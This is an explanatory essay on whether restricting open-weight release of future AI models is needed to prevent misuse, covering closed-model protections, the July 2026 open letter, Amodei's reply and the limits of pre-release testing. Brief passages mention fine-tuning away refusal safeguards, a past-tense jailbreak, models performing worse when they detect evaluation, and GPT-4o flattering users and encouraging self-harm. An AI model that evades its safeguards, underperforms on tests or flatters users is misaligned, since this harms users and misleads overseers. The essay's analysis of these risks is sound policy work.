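# Is restricting open-weight release of future AI models necessary to prevent misuse?

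## What open-weight release is and why it cannot be undone

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor their use and cut it off. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can be either. Companies in China, Europe and the United States published the weights of several very capable language models in 2026, and people disagree sharply over whether developers should also publish the weights of stronger future models.

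Those who favour restriction, meaning any rule that stops or delays the public release of weights, worry that a criminal or a hostile state could use a downloaded model to break into computer systems, or perhaps to make a pathogen, and that nobody could take the model back. Defenders of open release point to cheaper access, independent research and the danger of leaving a powerful technology in a few hands. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, contrasts Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants the United States to develop more open models, with Dario Amodei of the AI developer Anthropic, who favours more caution. The dispute is also commercial, since Nvidia sells chips to those who run models of either kind, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

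### What weights are and what a download allows

A language model is essentially a very long calculation. Software converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with billions or trillions of stored values, called weights, through multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights start as random numbers, and training on an enormous body of text gradually adjusts them until the predictions are good. Whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming is then in the weights. The software that runs the calculation is short by comparison, and good versions are free.

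Publishing the weights therefore hands over the expensive part. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying it costs no more than any other large file transfer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, takes up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, or 1.4 terabytes if each weight is rounded to half a byte, which loses some precision. A few ordinary disks can hold the model, but a single consumer graphics card almost certainly cannot run it, as 问舟 (2026) pointed out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Users of the largest open-weight models need to own or rent servers.

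Anyone who has the weights and the hardware can run the model for any purpose without contacting the developer. They can also alter it, most often by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen to change what the model does, and they can pass on copies, altered or not. Licences set varying legal limits on these uses. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the French company Mistral planned its own licence for Large 4. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue someone who breaks it, but it does not prevent that person from running the model.

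News coverage often calls open-weight models "open source", which is usually inaccurate. Open-source software comes with its source code and a permissive licence. The nearest equivalent for a model would include the training code and training data, but most developers who publish weights release neither. Outsiders can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it.

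Openness is better understood as a scale, and Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels. At the first, outsiders cannot use the model at all. At the second, people can use it only through a particular application, such as the image generator Midjourney. At the third, other programs can call it through an application programming interface (API), as with Anthropic's Claude 4. At the fourth, customers can also fine-tune it through the API while the weights stay on the developer's machines; their example is OpenAI's GPT-5. The fifth is open-weight release, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The last two add training code and data, first with restrictions on use and then without any. The important step for misuse is the fifth, where the weights leave the developer's control. Publishing code and data as well helps researchers a great deal, but probably adds much less for someone who only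 wants to use the model to do harm.

### The protections of a closed model

Developers of closed models rely on several layers of protection, and most of them depend on the model staying where it is.

| Protection | How it works in a closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Training shapes the model to decline harmful requests | Comes with the weights, but users can remove it |
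| Input and output filters | Separate software blocks dangerous questions and answers | Users can leave the filters out |
| Account checks | The developer verifies customers before giving access | A copy works without an account |
| Monitoring | The developer looks for signs of misuse and closes accounts | The developer cannot see private use |
| Patches | The developer corrects the model for all users at once | Users decide whether to install a new version |
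| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Existing copies go on working |

Of the six, only refusal training is part of the weights, and it can have a considerable effect in an unaltered model. Mistral measured an average refusal rate of 96.6% for Large 4, as released, on three public sets of malicious cyber requests. That was the highest rate among the open models it compared; the lowest was DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, at about half. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* warns that users can remove such safeguards "quickly and cheaply". In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) counted thousands of published text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A high refusal rate is therefore good evidence about how a model will respond to careless or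 casual users, but weak evidence about determined ones. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data or try to make safeguards harder to remove, and these measures do stay with the weights.

Filters are programs separate from the model. Anthropic, for instance, screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone who downloads them can run the model without it. The UK AI Security Institute still sees some value in publishing filters, because they prevent accidents, hinder unsophisticated users and give other companies a component to build into their products.

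Developers can check accounts, monitor use, patch a model and withdraw it only because users reach the model through them. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. A developer can also withdraw a model abruptly. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic suspended access to one of them, Claude Fable 5. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in the same month, so no government or company could now suspend access to it in that way.

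A developer who regrets releasing a model can still slow its spread. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most people get their models, can delete the files. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but not to motivated ones, who can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a safer and better version and hope that users switch to it. Neither step removes copies that people have already downloaded.

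A closed model's protections depend on keeping its weights secure, because anyone who obtained them through theft or a leak would have the same control over them as someone who had downloaded an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

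### Irreversibility, lack of monitoring and modifiability

Casper and colleagues distinguish three properties of open-weight models: users can modify them as they like, use them without oversight, and spread them irreversibly. Publishing a model's weights makes all three possible at once, and discussions of open-weight models tend to conflate them. However, a measure that addresses one may leave the others unchanged.

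A developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one, as two OpenAI releases show. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Nobody had tampered with the model, and although OpenAI could monitor its use throughout, it solved the problem by going back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published in August 2025. If a similar fault had come to light in that model, the company could have offered a corrected version, but every faulty copy would have remained usable.

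The lack of monitoring matters even when users don't modify the model. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined GLM-5.2 and found that its safeguards, as published, allow it to help develop cyber exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), so an attacker has no need to modify it. Z.ai can in principle notice an attacker who uses its own service and close the account, but nobody is in a position to notice one who runs the same weights on a private server. This privacy is also one reason honest users want open weights, since a hospital or a bank can process confidential records without sending them to another company.

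Developers can let customers modify a model without publishing its weights. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-5 through OpenAI's API changes the model's behaviour, but OpenAI keeps the weights and can inspect the training examples and end the customer's access. Casper and colleagues note that several studies weakened models' safeguards through this kind of service. But a developer that discovers such an attack can close the gap, which it could not do if it had published the weights.

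Even if a safeguard survived every attempt to modify the model, the developer still could not monitor the model's use or undo its release. Delaying publication keeps all of a closed model's protections in place, but only until the weights are released.

### The open-weight models of late 2026

Three recent releases show what is now available for download. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the model uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at a time, which makes it cheaper to run than its size suggests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. In late October, Mistral published Large 4, a model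 with one trillion weights that it trained in its own European data centres. Amazon (2026) released Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights, on 1 December. Ergo is the first open-weight model the company has developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). On a set of tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo scored 65.4%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6% and Mistral Large 4 39.4%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached 85.3%. The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the test, though recent estimates of the lag run from a few months to just under a year.

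These models are too new for their download figures to mean much. Casper and colleagues reported in March 2026 that gpt-oss-120b, an older model, was being downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone. Downloads are a rough measure, since one company may fetch the same files many times and a single copy may serve thousands of people. Even so, at this scale it is unrealistic to trace every copy and ask for its deletion.

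### Testing before release

A developer cannot take back published weights, so what it learns before release matters a great deal. Capability tests, run before release, measure whether a model can do dangerous things. Testers might give the model real software flaws in an isolated computer environment and count how many it exploits, or ask it about handling pathogens and compare its answers with those of specialists. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the published version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting software flaws, against 33.3% for its predecessor.

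A score affects a release only if someone has decided how to respond to it. Many developers do this in a safety framework, which lists levels of dangerous ability and the precautions each level requires. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. That year, several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, but released them with additional safeguards. This is workable for a closed model, because the safeguards can include filters, account checks and monitoring. A developer planning to publish weights has fewer precautions to add, so if a result is worrying, its main options are to weaken the model, postpone the release or keep the weights private.

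Testing an open-weight model properly also takes more work. Testers who try only the finished model, with its refusals in place, learn what an ordinary user will encounter but little about what a hostile user could turn the model into. The UK AI Security Institute therefore calls for worst-case tests, in which testers fine-tune the model for harmful tasks before evaluating it. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models and reported that even the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

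Some developers now run further checks between launching a model and publishing its weights. Mistral offered Large 4 through its API on 6 October and scheduled the release of the weights for three weeks later, so that developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities could try the model first. Z.ai temporarily withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking abilities. Such steps are largely voluntary. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 before its launch, and that companies have no obligation to act on what government testers find.

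If a test finds a problem with a closed model after release, the developer can still patch or withdraw the model. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. CAISI could use its findings to warn defenders and inform decisions about later models, but the findings came too late to affect GLM-5.2's release.

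## The argument for restriction, premise by premise

If nobody can correct a mistake after publication, it may seem obvious that developers should keep the weights of stronger models private. But the permanence of a release does not by itself make restriction necessary. That conclusion depends on several further claims, and many people accept some of them while rejecting others. In full, the argument runs as follows:

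1. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible and removes the protections that a developer can maintain around a closed model.
2. Future models will be able to help people do severe harm, such as disabling critical computer systems or making a dangerous pathogen.
3. Misuse targets are too many and too varied for testing before release to cover. A misuse target is a particular system, institution, technique or group of people that someone could use a model to harm.
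4. No other safeguard, whether in the weights or in the outside world, is robust.
5. Restriction would prevent the harm at a tolerable cost.

Therefore, restricting the open-weight release of future models is necessary to prevent misuse.

This argument is a reconstruction from the work of different writers, and even those who come closest to its conclusion leave out or reject at least one step. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) asked who was leading the campaign against open weights and answered, "Nobody's admitted to it". By his account, most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral. Parts of the argument still come up constantly in public debate, usually without the rest.

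The argument depends on the third premise, the coverage premise, because if tests could reliably identify dangerous models, developers could publish the others, and the argument would support restricting only the models that fail. On its own, the premise establishes only that a good test result does not prove a model safe, and a model that nobody has proved safe may still be harmless. The conclusion "do not publish" also requires the assumption that developers bear the burden of proof before they take an irreversible step. Regulators of medicines and aircraft work on that basis, but software developers mostly do not. Techdirt (2026) defends the opposite default as the usual American one, which is to let a technology go ahead and then look for ways to reduce the harm.

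### What "necessary" means

No policy will prevent all misuse of AI, so "prevent misuse" has to mean keeping the risk of severe harm from open-weight models below a level society is willing to accept. People disagree about what that level is, and some disputes that appear to be about evidence are really about where to set it.

With that in place, three claims that often run together come apart:

- A restriction is **necessary** if every workable set of measures that keeps the risk acceptable includes it.
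- It is **sufficient** if it keeps the risk acceptable without further measures.
- It is the **best available** option if no other workable set of measures offers a better balance between the harm it prevents and what it costs.

A restriction could be necessary without being sufficient, for instance if thieves could still steal the weights of closed models. It could also be the best option without being necessary. This would be the case if strict controls on laboratories and their suppliers would also keep the risk acceptable, but at far greater expense.

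One adequate alternative is therefore enough to refute the claim that restriction is necessary. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a candidate for biology, which is to control the physical steps, such as DNA synthesis, specialised equipment and dangerous materials. These controls would work much the same whether the attacker's model was open or closed. But they would do nothing about cyberattacks, and an adequate alternative has to address every route to severe harm, where a route is a general method of attack that may work against many targets. Someone who defends restriction needs only one route that nothing else can block. However, the fourth premise also has to hold for combinations of safeguards, because several imperfect measures may be adequate together.

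Strictly speaking, restriction could be necessary even if the fifth premise were false, but its necessity would not then be a reason to act. A necessary measure can still be futile or have unacceptable drawbacks. If foreign developers went on publishing equally capable models, for example, a national restriction might achieve very little, and possibly nothing else would either. Restriction would then be "necessary" only in the empty sense that no successful policy omits it, because no policy would succeed.

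### Four kinds of restriction

People who argue about "banning open weights" may have any of four policies in mind.

A **ban on all open weights** would forbid publishing the weights of any model, however weak. Hardly anyone asks for this. *Frontier open-source and open-weight LLMs should be heavily regulated* (2026), an opinion piece on a personal website, opens with a call to ban such models, but it has little standing in the debate.

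A **ban above a capability level** would apply only to models that exceed a threshold of dangerous ability, or of a stand-in for it such as the amount of computing used in training. Chinese legal experts discussed a version of it at a roundtable in May 2026. According to a Reuters account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter (*AI #176 Part 2*, 2026), basic open-source tools would require a simple filing, more advanced ones would face security reviews, and the most sensitive models would be barred from public release or restricted to domestic use. Translations differ on the details, and the Chinese government has not adopted the scheme.

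A **delay** would postpone publication for a fixed period or until some condition is met, such as the owners of vulnerable software having had time to fix it. Mistral, for example, voluntarily delayed publishing Large 4 by three weeks.

A **ban on using certain countries' models** would forbid companies or individuals in one country to run models from another. It is not strictly a restriction on release, because it would not stop anyone from publishing weights. It belongs here because US officials were reportedly considering such a ban on Chinese models in July 2026, and much of that summer's argument was a reaction to it.

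The four policies rest on the premises to very different degrees.

| Restriction | 1. Irreversible release | 2. Severe harm | 3. Coverage | 4. No other safeguard | 5. Works at tolerable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all open weights | Needed | Needed | Needed in an extreme form | Needed | Needed, despite the loss of harmless models |
| Ban above a capability level | Needed | Needed for models above the line | Not needed, and awkward if tests draw the line | Needed above the line | Needed |
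| Delay | Needed | Needed | Helpful, since more time allows more tests | Needed only for the length of the delay | Needed; the danger must fall during the wait |
| Ban on using certain countries' models | Little bearing | Little bearing | Little bearing | Little bearing | Implausible as a defence against criminals |

The argument for a total ban requires the coverage premise to hold even for small, weak models, which is hard to believe. Testers can be fairly confident that a model that can barely write working code will not help anyone break into a power grid.

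The coverage premise both supports and weakens the case for a ban above a capability level. It gives a reason for caution about strong models, but if regulators rely on tests to decide which models are above the line, and the tests miss dangerous abilities, the ban will let dangerous models through. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We have no plan for preventing loss of control* proposes basing thresholds for open-weight models on training compute and perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) instead of tests, because people will keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. The commenter's example is Meta's Llama 3 405B, which users could later have turned into a strong reasoning model by methods that were unavailable when Meta published it in July 2024. But a compute threshold would catch a large model whose developer had carefully removed dangerous material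 from the training data, and it could miss a smaller model that had learned from a stronger model's answers.

Delaying release makes sense only if the world becomes safer in the meantime. That is plausible for known software flaws, which owners can patch, but much less plausible for dangers that take many years to defend against. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), suspects that every restriction is in practice a delay, because capable tools will spread anyway through theft, better open models and the efforts of states.

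The misuse argument provides almost no support for a ban on using foreign models, since an attacker who is already breaking the law will not be deterred by another rule. Supporters of a ban have to appeal to other reasons, such as espionage, dependence on a rival or the protection of domestic industry.

### Those who come closest to the argument

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early and unusually full case for restriction in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). GPT-4 and Llama 2 were new at the time, and they thought existing models had arguably not yet crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks. They were concerned about the models likely to follow soon, and they relied on the first premise, that a release cannot be undone.

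Seger and colleagues also questioned the comparison with open-source software, where publication tends to help defenders because many people can find a bug and fix it. They argued that flaws in a large model take more time and money to study, that fixes are often difficult, and that developers struggle to get all downstream users to adopt them. They thought much of what people value in openness could be achieved in other ways, such as releasing a model in stages or giving researchers and auditors controlled access without handing over the weights. They wanted governments to back these measures with oversight and, where the stakes were high enough, with licensing, liability or fines.

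Seger and colleagues concluded that some highly capable models would be too risky to open-source, "at least initially". In the terms used above, this is a ban above a capability level, though it might turn out to be a delay. They weighed risks against benefits, so they were claiming that restriction is the best available option for those models, which is weaker than claiming it is necessary. They also recommended that rigorous risk assessments inform each decision, which would make little sense if they thought testing was hopeless.

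In a section of *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) headed "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This", Mowshowitz argues that these models cannot be made safe. Mowshowitz starts from the first premise, expecting open-weight models to match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's closed Mythos models within about a year. The two realistic responses, on this view, are to repair enough vulnerable software in time or to live with the damage.

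This amounts to the first premise, the second, and the part of the fourth about safeguards in the weights. It does not yet show that restriction is necessary. Mowshowitz says people may judge the unsafe course worthwhile, and if software owners could repair enough flaws in time, that would be an alternative to restriction, at least for hacking. There is also an argument here for the fifth premise. Governments that fail to stop the release of very dangerous models may later resort to mass surveillance of the people who use them, which would restrict freedom more than keeping the weights private would have.

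In *AI #176 Part 2*, Mowshowitz concedes that some opponents of open models called for limits far too soon, and that open models passed the point at which he had expected them to cause serious harm and did not cause it. This is a reason to doubt anyone's confidence about which generation of models will be too dangerous to release, though it does not affect the claim that release is permanent.

Some people accept nearly all of the premises but not the conclusion. The LessWrong post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, from February 2026, argues that guardrails, monitoring and access controls all fail for open models, that help with biological weapons is already appearing in an early form, and that the only available defence is global surveillance, which governments could not set up in time. Yet the post does not support regulating open models now,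 because they are one of the few checks on the power of the leading AI companies. Alexander also doubts that open weights can last, but would rather wait for a first, smaller disaster than put political effort into a ban. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, published by Transformer, takes a middle position that combines stronger safeguards, more resilient societies and clear thresholds for open release. These writers disagree mostly about the fifth premise, the downsides of restriction, and hardly at all about whether a released model can be controlled.

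### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The immediate cause of the summer's dispute was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering measures including sanctions on Chinese developers it accused of distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

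Twenty-five companies and organisations answered on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia published. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX joined later, but Anthropic did not sign. Microsoft's copy of the letter gives a total of more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

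The signatories concede the first premise almost entirely. They write that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers cannot control weights once they are published, and modified versions are hard to trace. They do not deny that attackers will use advanced AI. But they reject prohibition, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of the attackers, and that outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses in a model they can examine. Closed models can also fail or be breached, they add, and relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure. The rest of the letter makes the economic case that open weights lower prices, increase competition, and let customers keep control of their data. The signatories warn that "premature restrictions" would drive innovation overseas.

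This contradicts the fourth and fifth premises, and the letter gives little evidence for it beyond the history of open-source software, a comparison that Seger and colleagues had questioned. The long list of signatories is better evidence of the letter's political weight than of its claim about safety. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that how a company makes its money helps predict its view. OpenAI, which like Anthropic earns its money from closed models, is a partial exception because it signed, although signing committed it to very little.

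Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression, which it could do whether or not anyone publishes the weights. His second fear is that models will be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may well pose more of this second kind of risk than closed ones, for the reasons in the first premise. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledged that such a ban would protect American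 AI companies from competition.

Amodei instead asked the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customer control, but disagreed that open weights necessarily favour defenders. His main worry was biology.

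### Why the coverage premise is aimed at testing first

Amodei argues that whether open-weight models add risk, and whether developers can reduce it, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Under this test-first approach, each capable model is examined and developers may publish the ones that pass. If it works, no broader restriction is necessary. The signatories of the letter could accept much of this approach, since they too want protections to follow demonstrated harms.

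The coverage premise is that safety tests cover too few targets for a pass to justify publishing a model's weights. Suppose that testers try a model on fifty pieces of software and a few dozen laboratory problems, and it does nothing alarming. An attacker can still choose among many thousands of other programs, or look for a weakness in a bank's procedures that no tester thought of. If results on one target are a poor guide to results on the next, a pass offers little assurance, and doubling the number of tests would not change this much. The objection is weaker where attacks on many targets depend on the same skill, because testers could then measure that skill.

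Wrongly passing a model is also worse when the model is open-weight, because its developer can't recall the weights once they are public. The same score on the same test therefore implies more risk for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Amodei's proposal to test both kinds of model can account for this, but only if regulators set a stricter standard for models whose developers intend to publish the weights.

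None of the sources above states the coverage premise in full. Mowshowitz comes closest when he ridicules the idea that society can harden itself against "the three specific things I can think of to worry about". He is talking about defences, but testers also prepare for the harms they have imagined. Seger and colleagues observe in a footnote that outsiders can fine-tune a published model and connect it to other systems, which changes its range of behaviour in ways no one can test beforehand. That is a different problem, because it would arise even if there were only one misuse target. Testers can partly address it by fine-tuning the model themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but fine-tuning does not help with a target nobody has thought of.

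### Whether mandatory testing amounts to a ban

Critics say that Amodei rejects a ban on open-weight models in name only. Techdirt says he wants to ban the conditions that make good ones possible. It makes the strong objection that if tests catch dangerous abilities wherever they came from, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and mainly hurts cheaper competitors. (Amodei supports the crackdown chiefly because of the race with China, not to prevent misuse.) Techdirt also fears that compulsory testing will become an expensive formality that only the largest companies can afford. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, makes a similar complaint in Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. The DMV is the American office that licenses drivers, and Sacks expects long queues of models waiting for approval while China goes ahead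 without such delays.

Amodei answers that the rules should fall on the strongest companies. He says that many of the regulations Anthropic has favoured exempt less capable models, or developers below a certain revenue or training budget. In a post quoted in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), he wrote that good rules can "leave room for open-weights models" and still deal with the dangers particular to them. Mishcon de Reya thinks exempting models below a capability threshold is the right structure, but does not want AI companies to set the threshold alone.

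Exemptions deal with the burden on universities and start-ups, but they do not help the developers of leading open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which any sensible threshold would include. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes and wrote that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fall short of high safety standards, as BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* reports. Nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model, so it can only be blocked beforehand. A developer whose model falls short then has to change the model or keep the weights private.

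Alexander argues that because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, a statement that supports only models without dangerous capabilities may soon exclude the leading ones. He calls Anthropic's position ambiguous on this point, which seems fair. If the standard were strict and hostile users could defeat every safeguard, mandatory testing would have the same effect on the strongest models as a ban above a capability level. A more lenient standard or better safeguards would avoid this. Amodei hopes for better safeguards and mentions experimental work by Anthropic and AE Studio on models with removable compartments for dangerous knowledge. He also accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to agree to it.

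## Why testing before release may miss dangerous abilities

Amodei's test-first approach works only if a model that passes is very likely to be safe to publish. People who accept the coverage premise doubt that it is, for three reasons. There are so many misuse targets that testers may never try the one that matters. They may try it but fail to bring out an ability the model already has. Or the model may be harmless during testing and become dangerous after release, when someone gives it better tools or trains it further. These gaps need different remedies. For example, running more tests leaves fewer targets untested but does little about an ability that nobody yet knows how to bring out.

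### What a negative result can establish

A model that fails at a dangerous task in a test may still be able to do it, because the testers may have gone about it badly. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that testing can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. They say there is no principled way to tell whether testers have got the most out of the model.

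In February 2026 David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, made the same point to the Canadian House of Commons, saying that existing tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Krueger and adds that in the same month Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that ruling out the next level of ability might soon be "difficult or impossible".

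Still, a developer deciding whether to publish a model needs a good estimate of the danger more than it needs proof. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out how far a clean test result should change that estimate. Suppose a dangerous model would produce a harmful result in a fraction p of trials, and an acceptable model in half that fraction. If testers run n independent trials and see no harmful result, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of

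((1 − p/2) / (1 − p))ⁿ

The table applies this formula to a test of 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests.

| How often a dangerous model produces a harmful result | Factor by which 520 clean trials raise the odds of "acceptable" | Clean trials needed to raise them tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 | about 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 | about 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 | about 46,000 |
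| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 | about 460,000 |

Someone might at first think a model is equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable, then see it complete a test with no harmful results. If a dangerous model would produce harmful results 1 time in 100, that test would raise the odds that the model is acceptable to 14 to 1. If it would produce them only 1 time in 100,000, the odds would barely change. Kaur checked eight existing test suites against this standard and found them large enough for common harms, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

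Rare successes matter because attackers can keep trying. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview about a thousand times to look for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The most serious of several dozen findings was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total. If only one run in a thousand finds such a flaw, a tester who makes a hundred attempts has about a 90% chance of missing it.

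Kaur argues that testing can still be informative, and that a few well-designed trials can be worth more than thousands of poor ones. A trial's value depends on how differently dangerous and acceptable models would perform. In Kaur's illustrative example, a skilled team would succeed 90% of the time with a dangerous model and 10% of the time with an acceptable one, so a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the team would succeed equally often with both kinds of model, the test provides no evidence of which kind it has, however high the success rate.

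One of Anthropic's biology trials came close to this ideal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the company asked people with biology doctorates to plan a catastrophic biological attack. None produced a plan without critical shortcomings, but leading specialists consistently produced largely feasible ones. Because experts could do the task, the failures are evidence that the model could not take an expert's place. Anthropic concluded that the risk of novel chemical or biological weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone, but "with substantial uncertainty".

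All these calculations assume that trials are independent, which they may not be. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that in some experiments models performed worse under evaluation than in other settings. If a model detects a test and performs below its ability, it will probably do so in every trial, so adding more trials would mostly repeat the same error.

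### Targets nobody thought to test

Developers choose their tests by imagining how someone might do harm and then finding tasks that represent it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this limits the tests to what developers can imagine. A language model that had also learned from genetic data, for instance, might identify biological dangers that human specialists have overlooked. Bengio and colleagues likewise consider it very difficult to design tests for every possible failure of a system with so many uses. As an example, they cite researchers who got past some models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

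The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reviewed open-weight models in 2024. In *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, the agency accepted that testing helps show what a model can technically do, but wrote that testing "cannot anticipate the many ways that a model might be used". One of its examples was faked video. A test can measure how convincing the video is, but the harm also depends on who makes it, and NTIA thought the risk greater once schoolchildren everywhere could fake videos of their classmates. The agency did not treat this as a reason for restriction. It expected openness to increase both benefits and risks, and thought the future too uncertain to say which would be greater.

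Some known dangers cannot be tested directly. Testers cannot lawfully attack a working power grid, and nobody should make a dangerous virus to find out whether a model's instructions are correct. Testers instead use substitutes, such as practice networks or written laboratory protocols. Barnett and Thiergart warn against reading too much into the results. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set, testers can expect a similar score on other questions from that set, but they cannot assume that it will succeed in 60% of real attacks, or in no more than 60%.

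Small gaps in test coverage can add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 200 routes to harm and that a new model has a 1% chance of being dangerous on each, independently of the others. If testers examine 90% of the routes and never make a mistake, 20 routes remain untested. The chance that the model is dangerous on at least one of these is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If they examine only half the routes, the chance rises to about 63%.

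These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how many routes there are or how likely a model is to be dangerous on each, and the overall risk depends heavily on both. With 20 untested routes, a 0.1% chance per route would bring the overall risk down to about 2%, while a 5% chance would raise it to 64%. The calculation also assumes that the routes are independent, but a model that is poor at one kind of attack is often poor at related kinds. A danger that testers miss causes harm only if someone finds and uses it.

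### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

Even a test of the right target can miss dangerous abilities if it is done badly. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, on which the model GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, known as a scaffold. It exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Benchmark scores do not translate directly into successful attacks on real systems, but the original 5% badly underestimated what the model could do on this test.

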